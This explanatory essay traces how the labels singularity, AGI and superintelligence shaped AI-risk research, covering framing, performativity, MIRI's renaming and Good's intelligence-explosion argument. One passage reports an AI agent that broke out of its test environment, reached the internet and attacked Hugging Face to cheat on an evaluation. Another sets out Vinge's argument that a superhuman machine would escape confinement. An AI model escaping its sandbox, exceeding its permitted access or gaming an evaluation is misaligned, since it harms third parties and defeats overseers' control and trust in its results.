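# How the terms singularity, AGI and superintelligence shaped research on AI risk

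## How a name can influence research

Research on AI risk is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause very large-scale harm, in the worst case by ending human life, and how to prevent it. A handful of mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers started the field. It moved into small non-profit institutes around 2000, and teams at AI companies, universities and government bodies now work on it. Much of its vocabulary builds on the terms singularity, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

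The singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than people change the world too fast or too deeply for anyone to foresee what follows. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put "singularity" into print in a recollection of his colleague John von Neumann, and the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in writing about future weapons, a decade before the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin chose it as a book title. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its present definition, which is close to what the statistician I. J. Good had earlier called the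 "ultraintelligent machine".

| Label | First use in this sense | Main uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | 1958 (Ulam); 1983 for machine intelligence (Vinge) | 1993 (Vinge's essay) to 2005 (Kurzweil's book) |
| AGI | 1997 (Gubrud) | 2007 (Goertzel and Pennachin's book); from the mid-2010s in AI companies |
| Superintelligence | 1998 (Bostrom); 1965 for the idea (Good) | 2014 (Bostrom's book); from 2023 in companies and governments |

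Labels also have connotations, the things they suggest beyond their stated definitions. "Singularity" is a term from mathematics and physics for a point where the normal description breaks down, so it suggests a sudden break. "General intelligence" sounds like one faculty in one mind, and "super" suggests no obvious upper limit. The definitions require none of this. A thousand separate programs could together do most intellectual tasks, and an intellect better than ours could take decades to arrive and still have firm limits. The connotations may still have influenced the field's research agenda, meaning the problems it treats as worth working on and their order of priority. Scholars of communication, finance and technology have each described a way words can do this, though none of them had AI risk in mind.

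### Frames packed into a word

A frame presents a matter so that some problems, causes and remedies stand out over others. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), the usual starting point, lists four functions of a frame: defining a problem, naming its cause, passing a moral judgement and proposing a remedy. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, though a whole text may not perform all four. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side.

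In the sentence "Companies are racing to build a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control," the problem is that humans may lose control of a machine more capable than its makers. The cause is competition, together with the fact that engineers can build more than they can control. The judgement is that the companies are reckless. The remedy, which the sentence only implies, is to slow down or to solve the control problem first. The second option leads to alignment research, which tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good.

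In "Companies are rushing out decision software that nobody has properly tested," the problem is that people are wrongly refused loans or jobs, the cause is careless testing and weak rules, the judgement is negligence, and the remedy is audits and legal liability. Both sentences could be true of the same company at the same time, but someone who starts from the first will look for mathematicians, and someone who starts from the second will look for auditors and lawyers. The noun explains only part of this difference, though. Most of the blame in the first sentence comes from "racing", and a writer could use "superintelligence" without that word.

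A single term can carry much of a frame. Entman, borrowing the example of "affirmative action" from the sociologist William Gamson, argues that once most people accept a term, a speaker who uses a different one may lose credibility or not be understood. This puts pressure even on people who dislike the term's connotations. A researcher who thinks "AGI" is a poor concept may still have to use it in a grant application because the reader is looking for it.

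The best-known evidence that wording can change decisions is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the description gave the number of lives saved, 72 percent preferred the certain option (200 people saved) to a gamble with the same average result. When the description gave the number of deaths, only 22 percent chose the same option, now described as 400 people dying.

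It is much less clear how far that carries over to researchers. The subjects had a few lines of text and no prior opinion, whereas a scientist choosing a problem has months to think, colleagues to consult and usually some firm views. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience. His example was a person with strong civil-liberties convictions who rejects mandatory AIDS testing even when the survey question mentions only public health. Experts do use frames, however. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals, from 2021 and 2023, with computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. The professionals used frames to cope with the pace of news and to decide who was responsible for what, and one of their main disputes was whether to slow AI down or speed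 it up. The study describes the frames in use but does not measure their effects.

### Statements that change what they describe

The second mechanism is performativity, the power of a statement or theory to change the thing it describes. The word goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who explained it to BBC radio listeners in 1956. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* recounts his example, the "I do" of a wedding. The person who says it is entering a marriage, not making a true or false report about one. The words work only under certain conditions, such as that both partners are free to marry and that someone with the right authority conducts the ceremony.

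Austin then rejected the distinction, because even saying "the door is open" is an act that informs or reminds somebody. He instead separated what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as betting or warning, from the effects the speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as alarm. Ortmann (2026), in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, thinks later users of the term have neglected this step. The effects a label could have on research are mostly of the second kind. Calling a machine superintelligent does not make it so, but it may alarm a minister into funding a laboratory.

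The American sociologist Robert Merton had already described one such effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Its central parable is about a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour of insolvency, believe it and withdraw their money. The false belief leads to behaviour that makes it true, and the people who spread the rumour can afterwards say they were right all along. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail.

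Another sociologist, Donald MacKenzie, followed the French scholar Michel Callon in applying these ideas to the study of economics, and sorted the possible effects of a theory into grades. Mäki (2013) quotes the definitions in *Performativity*, a hostile but careful reading. Performativity is "generic" when people in the economy, or its regulators, use some piece of economics. It is "effective" when that use affects economic processes. It is "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when the use makes those processes more like the theory's description of them. Counterperformativity occurs when the use makes them less like that description.

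The grades apply fairly easily to labels. If a laboratory puts "AGI" in its mission statement, the use is generic. If the laboratory then hires different people because of the label, the use is effective. The use would be Barnesian if companies built a single all-purpose system because they had assumed that general intelligence is a single thing. Warnings of a sudden jump would be counterperformative if they prevented the jump by persuading developers to release their systems in small steps.

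### The option-pricing case

*An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes in detail the case from finance that made performativity famous. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price on or before a set date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published an equation for what an option should cost, which Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, derived in another way. The equation relied on several assumptions, most of them very inaccurate for the markets of 1973: that share prices follow a particular kind of random walk, that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow freely at the lowest interest rate to buy shares, and that there is no penalty for short selling (selling shares one has borrowed).

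Option prices did not fit the formula well either. Black and Scholes checked it against the diaries of a New York broker and found only a rough match. An organised options exchange opened in Chicago that year, and Scholes's student Dan Galai found that its prices were even further from the formula.

Then traders began to use the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which showed which options on a given share were expensive or cheap relative to one another. Traders sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones to cover their risk, which pulled market prices towards the theoretical ones. By the second half of the 1970s, the gaps between the two no longer mattered economically. The formula also began to pass its main statistical test, which works backwards from each option's price to the volatility, or size of price swings, that the formula would need to produce it. If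 the formula holds, all options on the same share with the same end date should give the same volatility.

The assumptions also became more realistic. A lawyer for the Chicago exchange recalled that the equation had rid options of their reputation as gambling, which helped the market grow. American rules limited how much stock a person could buy with borrowed money, but professional dealers won an exemption for positions close to the hedge that the equation prescribed, so the theory helped make one of its own assumptions more accurate. Computers also contributed by cutting the cost of trading, and free-market economists were campaigning for looser rules independently of the equation.

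When the American stock market crashed in October 1987, one index future fell so far in a day that, under the equation's random-walk assumption, the fall had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The equation fitted prices less well after the crash. MacKenzie uses this to answer the objection that the equation was simply correct and traders took a few years to learn it. If so, they should not have unlearned it. This is a good answer to the claim that the equation was a timeless truth, but a weaker one to the claim that it was a decent approximation for calm markets and traders found out where it stopped working. The breakdown alone is also not enough to show counterperformativity, a term MacKenzie and Bamford reserve for cases where using a model undermines the model's own premises.

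It is unclear how much the case proves. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that the claim that ideas shape markets can be either trivial or extreme. It is trivially true that ideas enter into making markets, since people make them. The extreme version, which MacKenzie himself calls crude, is that any formula would have worked if important enough people had proposed it. The interesting cases lie between the two, and they may not be common. *Questioning the performativity thesis (2009)* examines the American government's auctions of radio frequencies, which economists helped to design, and concludes that the auctions did not make auction theory true. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, also accept that the performativity of economics has limits.

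Mäki's main objection is to the word "performativity". Saying "I promise" is promising, but publishing an equation is not trading. The equation had effects only because people learned it, believed it and acted on it, so he writes that people, not theories, shape the economy. Ortmann replies that Austin's scheme has room for such indirect effects, though he also finds the lines between MacKenzie's grades of performativity blurred, since traders who adopt a model have already changed the market they belong to. Mäki's point is useful whoever is right about Austin. Anyone who claims that the word "superintelligence" shaped research has to identify who read it, what they concluded, and what they did next that they would not otherwise have done.

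A label also has much less influence than a price sheet. Traders could use the sheet's prices that same morning to make a profit. The term "AGI" can at most point researchers in a direction, and they may not learn for years whether it was worth following.

### Promises that become requirements

A label can also imply a promise, and the sociology of expectations studies how promises affect science and technology. An academic network on the subject dates from 2002, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is an editorial on the approach in an innovation journal. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) starts from the observation that a new technology needs money and momentum before anyone can show that it is useful, and that expectations supply both.

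Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described in 1998 how a promise about a research field becomes a requirement. Researchers promise that the field will deliver something, and funders and managers write the promise into their plans. Those who took the money must then show progress towards it, and their competitors must state their position on it. Whatever prevents progress becomes an official problem with a budget. This happens whether or not the promise is false, although the Expectations Network's *About the network* observes that early hype often turns out to be vastly greater than the results.

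Threats can influence research in the same way as promises. Suppose a foundation accepts that superintelligence is the main danger from AI. An applicant who studies errors in medical software now has to explain how the work relates to superintelligence or apply elsewhere, even if the applicant's opinions haven't changed. Names seem more likely to shape research agendas through funding in this way than by directly changing scientists' minds. Funding also leaves more evidence of their influence, in calls for proposals and grant reports.

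A vague name may be an advantage. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a sharp critique of the companies pursuing AGI, draws on earlier work to argue that a broad promise survives disappointment better than a narrow one because its backers can reinterpret it.

### Testing whether a label mattered

It is hard to show that a name has influenced research. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, contrasts two cases that look alike to the people involved. In one, a teacher believes a pupil is gifted and teaches her better, so she does well. In the other, the pupil was already gifted and the teacher noticed. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the pupil would have done worse if the teacher had believed something else. For labels, this suggests asking whether the research changed after the label appeared, what reasons researchers gave for the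 change, and whether a different label would have led to the same work.

One test of a term's influence is whether a problem gained attention after the term did. If researchers were already working on sudden jumps in AI ability before "singularity" caught on, the word did not start that work, though it may have spread it. This test is better at ruling out influence than at proving it, because another event, such as the release of an impressive new system, can draw attention to both the word and the problem.

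Founders, funders and authors sometimes explain why they chose or dropped a word. A letter or strategy document from the period is better evidence of their reasons than a recollection twenty years later. But stated reasons can make a word's influence look larger or smaller than it was. Biggs doubts, for instance, that white Americans denied black children good schools because they believed them less able; the belief looks more like a rationalisation of hatred and fear. Likewise, a funder may cite "superintelligence" to justify a grant it had already decided to make for other reasons. People may also be influenced by a word without noticing, and so never mention it.

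The most telling test of a name's influence, and the rarest, is substitution, in which the word changes but the people and the arguments stay the same. Kahneman and Tversky's disease question is a laboratory version. The nearest equivalent outside the laboratory is an organisation that renames itself or its subject while keeping its staff, but the renaming usually has a motive that could have changed the research by itself. Experiments on wording avoid that problem, but reading a word once in a survey is very different from working for ten years at an institute named after it. Biggs also treats experiments on belief as giving a lower bound, because subjects suspect manipulation and only half-believe what they hear.

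A simpler explanation than the influence of names is that arguments, money and engineering progress set the research agenda, and labels follow. Good made the case for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, in 1965, some three decades before Gubrud wrote of AGI or Bostrom defined superintelligence. Readers persuaded by the argument will want to work on the problem whatever it is called. Similarly, researchers can study a system that can write software or deceive its testers whether or not anyone describes it as a step towards AGI.

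*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) traces the field from 1955 and draws on interviews with 25 specialists in Britain. In its account, the meaning of "AI" shifted because sponsors wanted industrial and military uses, and a science of thinking machines gradually narrowed into a set of applications. Many of the specialists admitted that they slightly exaggerated their promises to win funds, and some tailored their proposals to government strategy. This suggests that researchers can choose their words deliberately, which fits badly with the idea that the words guide their research.

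The two explanations make different predictions. If labels only follow research, changing a word should have little effect on problems, budgets or hiring, and a dramatic new system should redirect research whatever people call it. If labels also influence research, a group that changes its word should attract different applicants and critics, and eventually work on different problems, even if its arguments stay the same. Both explanations can hold for the same label at different times. For example, a founder may choose a word because donors like it, then spend a decade having to meet the expectations it created.

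## The word "singularity" and why its main institute gave it up

### From an obituary to a bestseller

The word "singularity" entered writing about the future through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technology and ways of life changing ever faster, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he did not say whether the phrase was his or von Neumann's. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as the mathematical term for a point near which a function takes almost every possible value.

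Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, connected the word to machine intelligence. In an interview quoted in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he remembered first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He reasoned that once a machine matched human intelligence, new ideas would stop coming from people, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He published the idea in January 1983 in a column for the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his first piece in print on the subject. In it he compared the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that writers like him could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war to hold progress back.

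Ten years later, Vinge expanded the column's argument into a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such intelligence could come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biology. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb.

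Much of the paper is about danger. Vinge thought competition made the singularity unstoppable if it was possible at all, since a government that banned an advance would ensure that somebody else got it first. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. A person shut in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly would probably find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. Strict built-in rules would not help either, because they would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. People could still influence the starting conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might be unclear. These arguments all follow from the premise of greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge could have made them without the word "singularity".

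Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Kurzweil based his forecasts on historical curves. Under his "law of accelerating returns", each technology helps to build the next, and money flows to whatever is improving, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows. Vinge had also dated the event, but he thought forecasting failed once machines passed human intelligence, whereas Kurzweil's forecasts extended sixteen years beyond his date for human-level AI.

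### Three meanings in one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, was annoyed by the confusion over what "singularity" meant. To clear it up, he distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
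| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after that |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

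The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099 assumes that forecasting still works after superhuman minds arrive, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. It also assumes that those minds will not push progress off the old trend, which contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed all this into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed that people who had read about the subject at third hand made up a fourth meaning, that some nerds were expecting an apocalypse.

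Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" and credited Bostrom with noticing the three main groups in 1998. One of the nine is the moment when progress shifts from speeding up to slowing down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people meant by the word.

The differences matter for anyone choosing what to work on. A believer in smooth curves would try to forecast a date and prepare for it. A believer in the intelligence explosion would try to make the first self-improving system safe before it starts improving, since there may be no time to fix it afterward. Someone who accepts the strong event-horizon claim would have little useful work to do.

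### What the mathematical metaphor claims

A simple equation shows when growth leads to a mathematical singularity, here a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Let *I* be some measure of intelligence, and suppose it grows according to

dI/dt = kIᵖ

The left side is the speed of improvement. On the right, *k* sets the overall pace, and *p* sets how strongly current ability feeds back into further improvement.

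When p = 1, doubling *I* doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. With k = 0.1 a year and a starting value of 1, *I* doubles every 6.9 years and stays finite at every date. When p = 2, doubling *I* makes improvement four times as fast. The first doubling then takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years and *I* reaches infinity at year 10.

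The two curves look similar at first. After five years the exponential curve is at 1.6 and the other is at 2. After nine years they are at 2.5 and 10, and after 9.9 years at 2.7 and 100. Any value of *p* above 1 makes the curve reach infinity at time 1/(k(p − 1)), but with p = 1.1 this takes a century.

Sandberg describes an early model of this type, which the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Machines of roughly human ability join the community of computer scientists, the larger community makes computers improve faster, and better computers add more machines to the community. The community's growth therefore depends on the square of its size. The model reaches infinity 4.6 years after machines match humans if people spend heavily on AI, or after 21.5 years with a hundredth of the spending.

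*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which applies the same equation to AI systems that help to build better AI, questions whether anyone in the field expects growth to become literally infinite, since some limit would slow it first. It also points out that the equation implicitly assumes the time needed for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round took at least a month, perhaps because experiments or chip-making could not go faster, growth could still be enormous, but it would not reach infinity on any particular date.

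None of Yudkowsky's three core claims needs *p* to be above 1. Accelerating change is compatible with ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil, who made the word "singularity" famous, found it hard to justify knowledge growing at a power of itself greater than 1, in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg quotes. He preferred a double exponential, which grows extremely fast but stays finite and so has no singularity. An event horizon requires no growth law, because a single leap to a much smarter mind would be enough.

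Only the intelligence explosion comes close to requiring a mathematical infinity, and only in a version where each generation of machines also works faster than the last. Yudkowsky's strong claim doesn't require one. If each improvement triggers slightly more than one other and every round takes equally long, growth is exponential, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

But Sandberg found that the word led people to assume the idea involved an actual infinity, and so to dismiss it as unphysical. He thought they misunderstood models. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and they show only where the theory stops applying. Several researchers fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and the fit was good until about 1970, when growth fell below the curve. Such a curve can therefore describe real growth for a long time, but a good fit doesn't show what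 will happen near that date, which is the part that matters for AI risk.

### Whether anyone can study what lies beyond

Vinge's meaning was potentially more damaging to research than Kurzweil's. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". If that were literally true, nobody could say whether one design for a superhuman machine was safer than another, and there would be no reason to fund research on the question.

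Futurists argued about what "singularity" meant on a mailing list in the late 1990s. After one member defined it as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, Bostrom (1997) replied that this definition made the singularity depend on the observer. Even if change were explosive by any measure, there would be no singularity for him if he could predict something meaningful about it. He proposed calling Vinge's concept "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosive change. He hoped the new name would be less useful as an excuse to stop thinking, and noted that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had warned a conference against using the concept that way.

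The economist Robin Hanson had a different objection. Hanson (1998) wrote that prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks, from any starting date. Proponents of the singularity seemed to be making a much stronger claim, that the rules changed at one special date, and he asked why.

Hanson also studied the period that was supposed to be unknowable. In a 1998 model that Sandberg summarises, machines become cheap enough to replace skilled workers instead of assisting them. Wages then fall along with the price of computers, and the economy doubles in months instead of years. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson defined a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, which means economists can still study what comes next.

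Yudkowsky used the chess computer Deep Blue to explain Vinge's argument for a horizon beyond which we can't predict the future. You would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move. But a spectator who can't predict a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will beat an amateur. Research on AI risk mostly requires predicting outcomes, such as whether a machine would try to escape, rather than individual moves. Vinge made such a prediction himself when he argued that a fast enough mind would get out of confinement.

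The people who knew the metaphor best, including the man who introduced it, kept working on the subject, but some of them plainly thought it could discourage others. It is impossible to know how many readers saw "unknowable" and took up a different subject.

### The Summits and the sceptics

The Singularity Institute used the word to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, a sense close to Vinge's core claim. Its main publicity came from the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it launched with Kurzweil in 2006. *The Singularity Wars*, a sympathetic history of the groups involved, describes the Summit as off-topic from the start. Well-known speakers talked about whatever technology interested them, and they gave the institute some respectability.

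Kurzweil was on the institute's board for part of this period. A reader who had checked the minutes replied to the essay that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil spent most of that time unaware that he was a board member. In 2008 Kurzweil helped found Singularity University, which taught people about new technologies and had almost nothing in common with the institute except the word "singularity" in its name.

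Mainstream AI researchers noticed the word's popularity and did not much like it. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scientific society for the field, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity when it described the panel's task. The members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. Many of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

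Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of human control over AI. Its subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and focusing on nearer-term problems. Some panelists thought non-experts had an exaggerated sense of urgency, and Horvitz and Selman gave Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same title as examples.

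However, the report treated the two terms differently. It mentioned the "technological singularity" as a utopian expectation, next to Kurzweil's name, and did not suggest any research on it. Some panelists wanted technical work on the "intelligence explosion" to define the term better, distinguish its possible forms and estimate how likely they are. This difference may be because "intelligence explosion" names a mechanism, which a sceptic can examine, while "singularity" had come to stand for one author's forecasts. The evidence for this is slight, as the report is short and does not explain its choice of words.

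A year later the philosopher David Chalmers gave "singularity" a proper academic hearing. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set aside the loose sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, and the strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He kept what he considered the core sense, Good's feedback loop, and put the case as an argument with three premises:

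1. There will be AI of at least human level before long.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon" within decades. Each premise also allowed for exceptions, such as a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop. Opponents now had to choose a premise to reject and give a reason, which was harder than ridiculing a chart.

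Chalmers thought academics had ignored the subject, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. That changed, at least among readers of the journal that published his paper. *The singularity* (Chalmers, 2012) is his reply to 26 contributions to a symposium on that paper.

The word deserves some credit. Chalmers wrote that an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit had spurred him to think further about the subject, and the AI company DeepMind found an early investor through the Summit. But Chalmers had become interested in these ideas as a student, before he first heard them called "the singularity" in 1997. The conference gave him an occasion to write about them, and the argument he defended was Good's.

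### A new name for the same mission

By 2012 the institute's staff suspected that its name was putting people off. They told their online supporters about a man who had found the institute's website and, unsure whether to take it seriously, sent its short summary to an AI researcher for an opinion. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, sent back a rebuttal of Kurzweil's curves of accelerating change. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and the institute's case for worrying about AI did not depend on it. Explaining this risked making things worse, because the distinction looked to outsiders like a squabble within a sect.

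The supporters disagreed about whether to change the name. One had watched a distinguished academic dismiss the institute because of it. Another pointed out that the staff were considering an expensive and risky change based on anecdotes. A third thought the name had advantages, since it attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas. Suggested replacements included the Center for AI Safety, which was popular, and the I. J. Good Institute, though several people objected that nobody knew who Good was. The staff said they almost certainly would not change the name within a year.

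Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and as part of the deal the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. Early in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its announcement, MIRI defended the blandness of the new name by citing its market research. Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that an organisation's activities can change over time. *The Singularity Wars* points out that the new name had the further benefit of avoiding "artificial intelligence", a phrase that had been an embarrassment in the software industry since the field's slump in the early 1990s.

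The renaming is about the closest the history of AI risk comes to a test of whether the argument depended on the word "singularity", because largely the same people went on making the same arguments under a different word. MIRI's mission and central argument did not change. It still wanted to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence would benefit society. In a long paper after the renaming, Yudkowsky examined how far gains in intelligence could be used to produce further gains. He called this subject "intelligence explosion" and distinguished it from the general speeding-up that people now often called a singularity. That he could make the argument without the old word suggests that it did not depend on it.

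MIRI did move towards technical research, but it described the new name as reflecting that shift, so the shift probably came first. It had also just passed its training in rational thinking to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and its conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. Giving up both would have left more time for research whatever the institute was called. One past donor, commenting on *The Singularity Wars*, said they expected to give more in future because MIRI no longer ran the Summit. The donor had found it bizarre that the institute gave stage time to people who disagreed with it.

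It is harder to tell whether the new name improved MIRI's credibility and recruitment. The market research recorded how researchers said they might feel, and there is no comparison of who applied before and after the change. Recruitment also had other problems. In the same discussion, a defender of the institute's strategy argued that its writing about AI had attracted some capable people but not enough, and that writing about rationality had worked better.

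The anecdote about the AI researcher is still some evidence because his mistake was so specific. He attacked a theory that the summary did not contain, and the institute's name is the obvious explanation. The word "singularity" probably affected who took the institute seriously but had little effect on which problems it chose.

### The word returns as a gradual process

MIRI gave up the word, but OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, used it in the title of his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which announced, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The essay contains all three of Yudkowsky's meanings of the word. Besides the event horizon, it describes an early intelligence explosion, calling the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". It also describes accelerating change as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

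Altman avoided the contradictions by weakening the claims. His event horizon still allows prediction, since he forecast systems with novel insights for 2026 and capable robots for 2027. It is a point of no return that people can pass without noticing much. This matches the physics of a large enough black hole, where a falling traveller would feel nothing special at the horizon. Altman called the singularity "gentle", rejecting the sudden break that the term had suggested since Vinge's column. In his account, each wonder becomes routine and people then expect it.

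In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted much the same thing that month in response to a post about recent advances. These included an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

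Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with the claim when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked him about it. He said the models had crossed a boundary, but they were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. He thought a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself.

That test differs from Vinge's, which concerned intelligence rather than independence. A machine that was far more intelligent than any person but did exactly as it was told would meet only Vinge's definition. Altman's gradual version is harder to test than either, because any new ability can count as a sign that the singularity has begun. Jackson advised concentrating on governance and on keeping people in control of the technology, and engineers can work on both without settling whether a singularity is under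 way.

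## Research that expected a sudden jump

The argument for expecting the sudden break that "singularity" suggests is older than the word's use for machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 view that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good had described the feedback loop by 1959. People who accepted the argument had a reason to expect a jump, whatever they called it, and those who expected a jump chose different research problems from those who did not.

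### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote the version that later authors quote. It has four steps:

1. Engineers will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
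4. Those machines can design better ones still, so an intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Given his definition, it is hard to deny that the machine could design better machines than its makers could. The weak point is step 4, because the earlier steps don't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If each generation were one percent better than the last and took ten years to build, steps 1 to 3 would still hold, but progress would be too slow to call an explosion.

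Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. People often leave out this condition. For example, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a collection on organism.earth, cuts the sentence off before it. But in the first sentence of his paper, Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early.

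### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that self-improving machines will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is hardly fast enough. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

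He gives five reasons for doubt. The claim is extraordinary and so needs unusually strong evidence. Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion research dollars in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks limit any process with many parts, so if engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm and can't speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms, also slow growth. Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than hardware capacity. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

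Thorstad then asks whether anyone has met this burden of proof. Chalmers had supported the explosion by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Turing, who invented a computer, from an average person, who would invent nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom's model reaches infinite intelligence after 18 months by assuming that improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter. Bostrom based this assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, and supposed that research effort had stayed roughly constant. But economists have estimated that sustaining Moore's law took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

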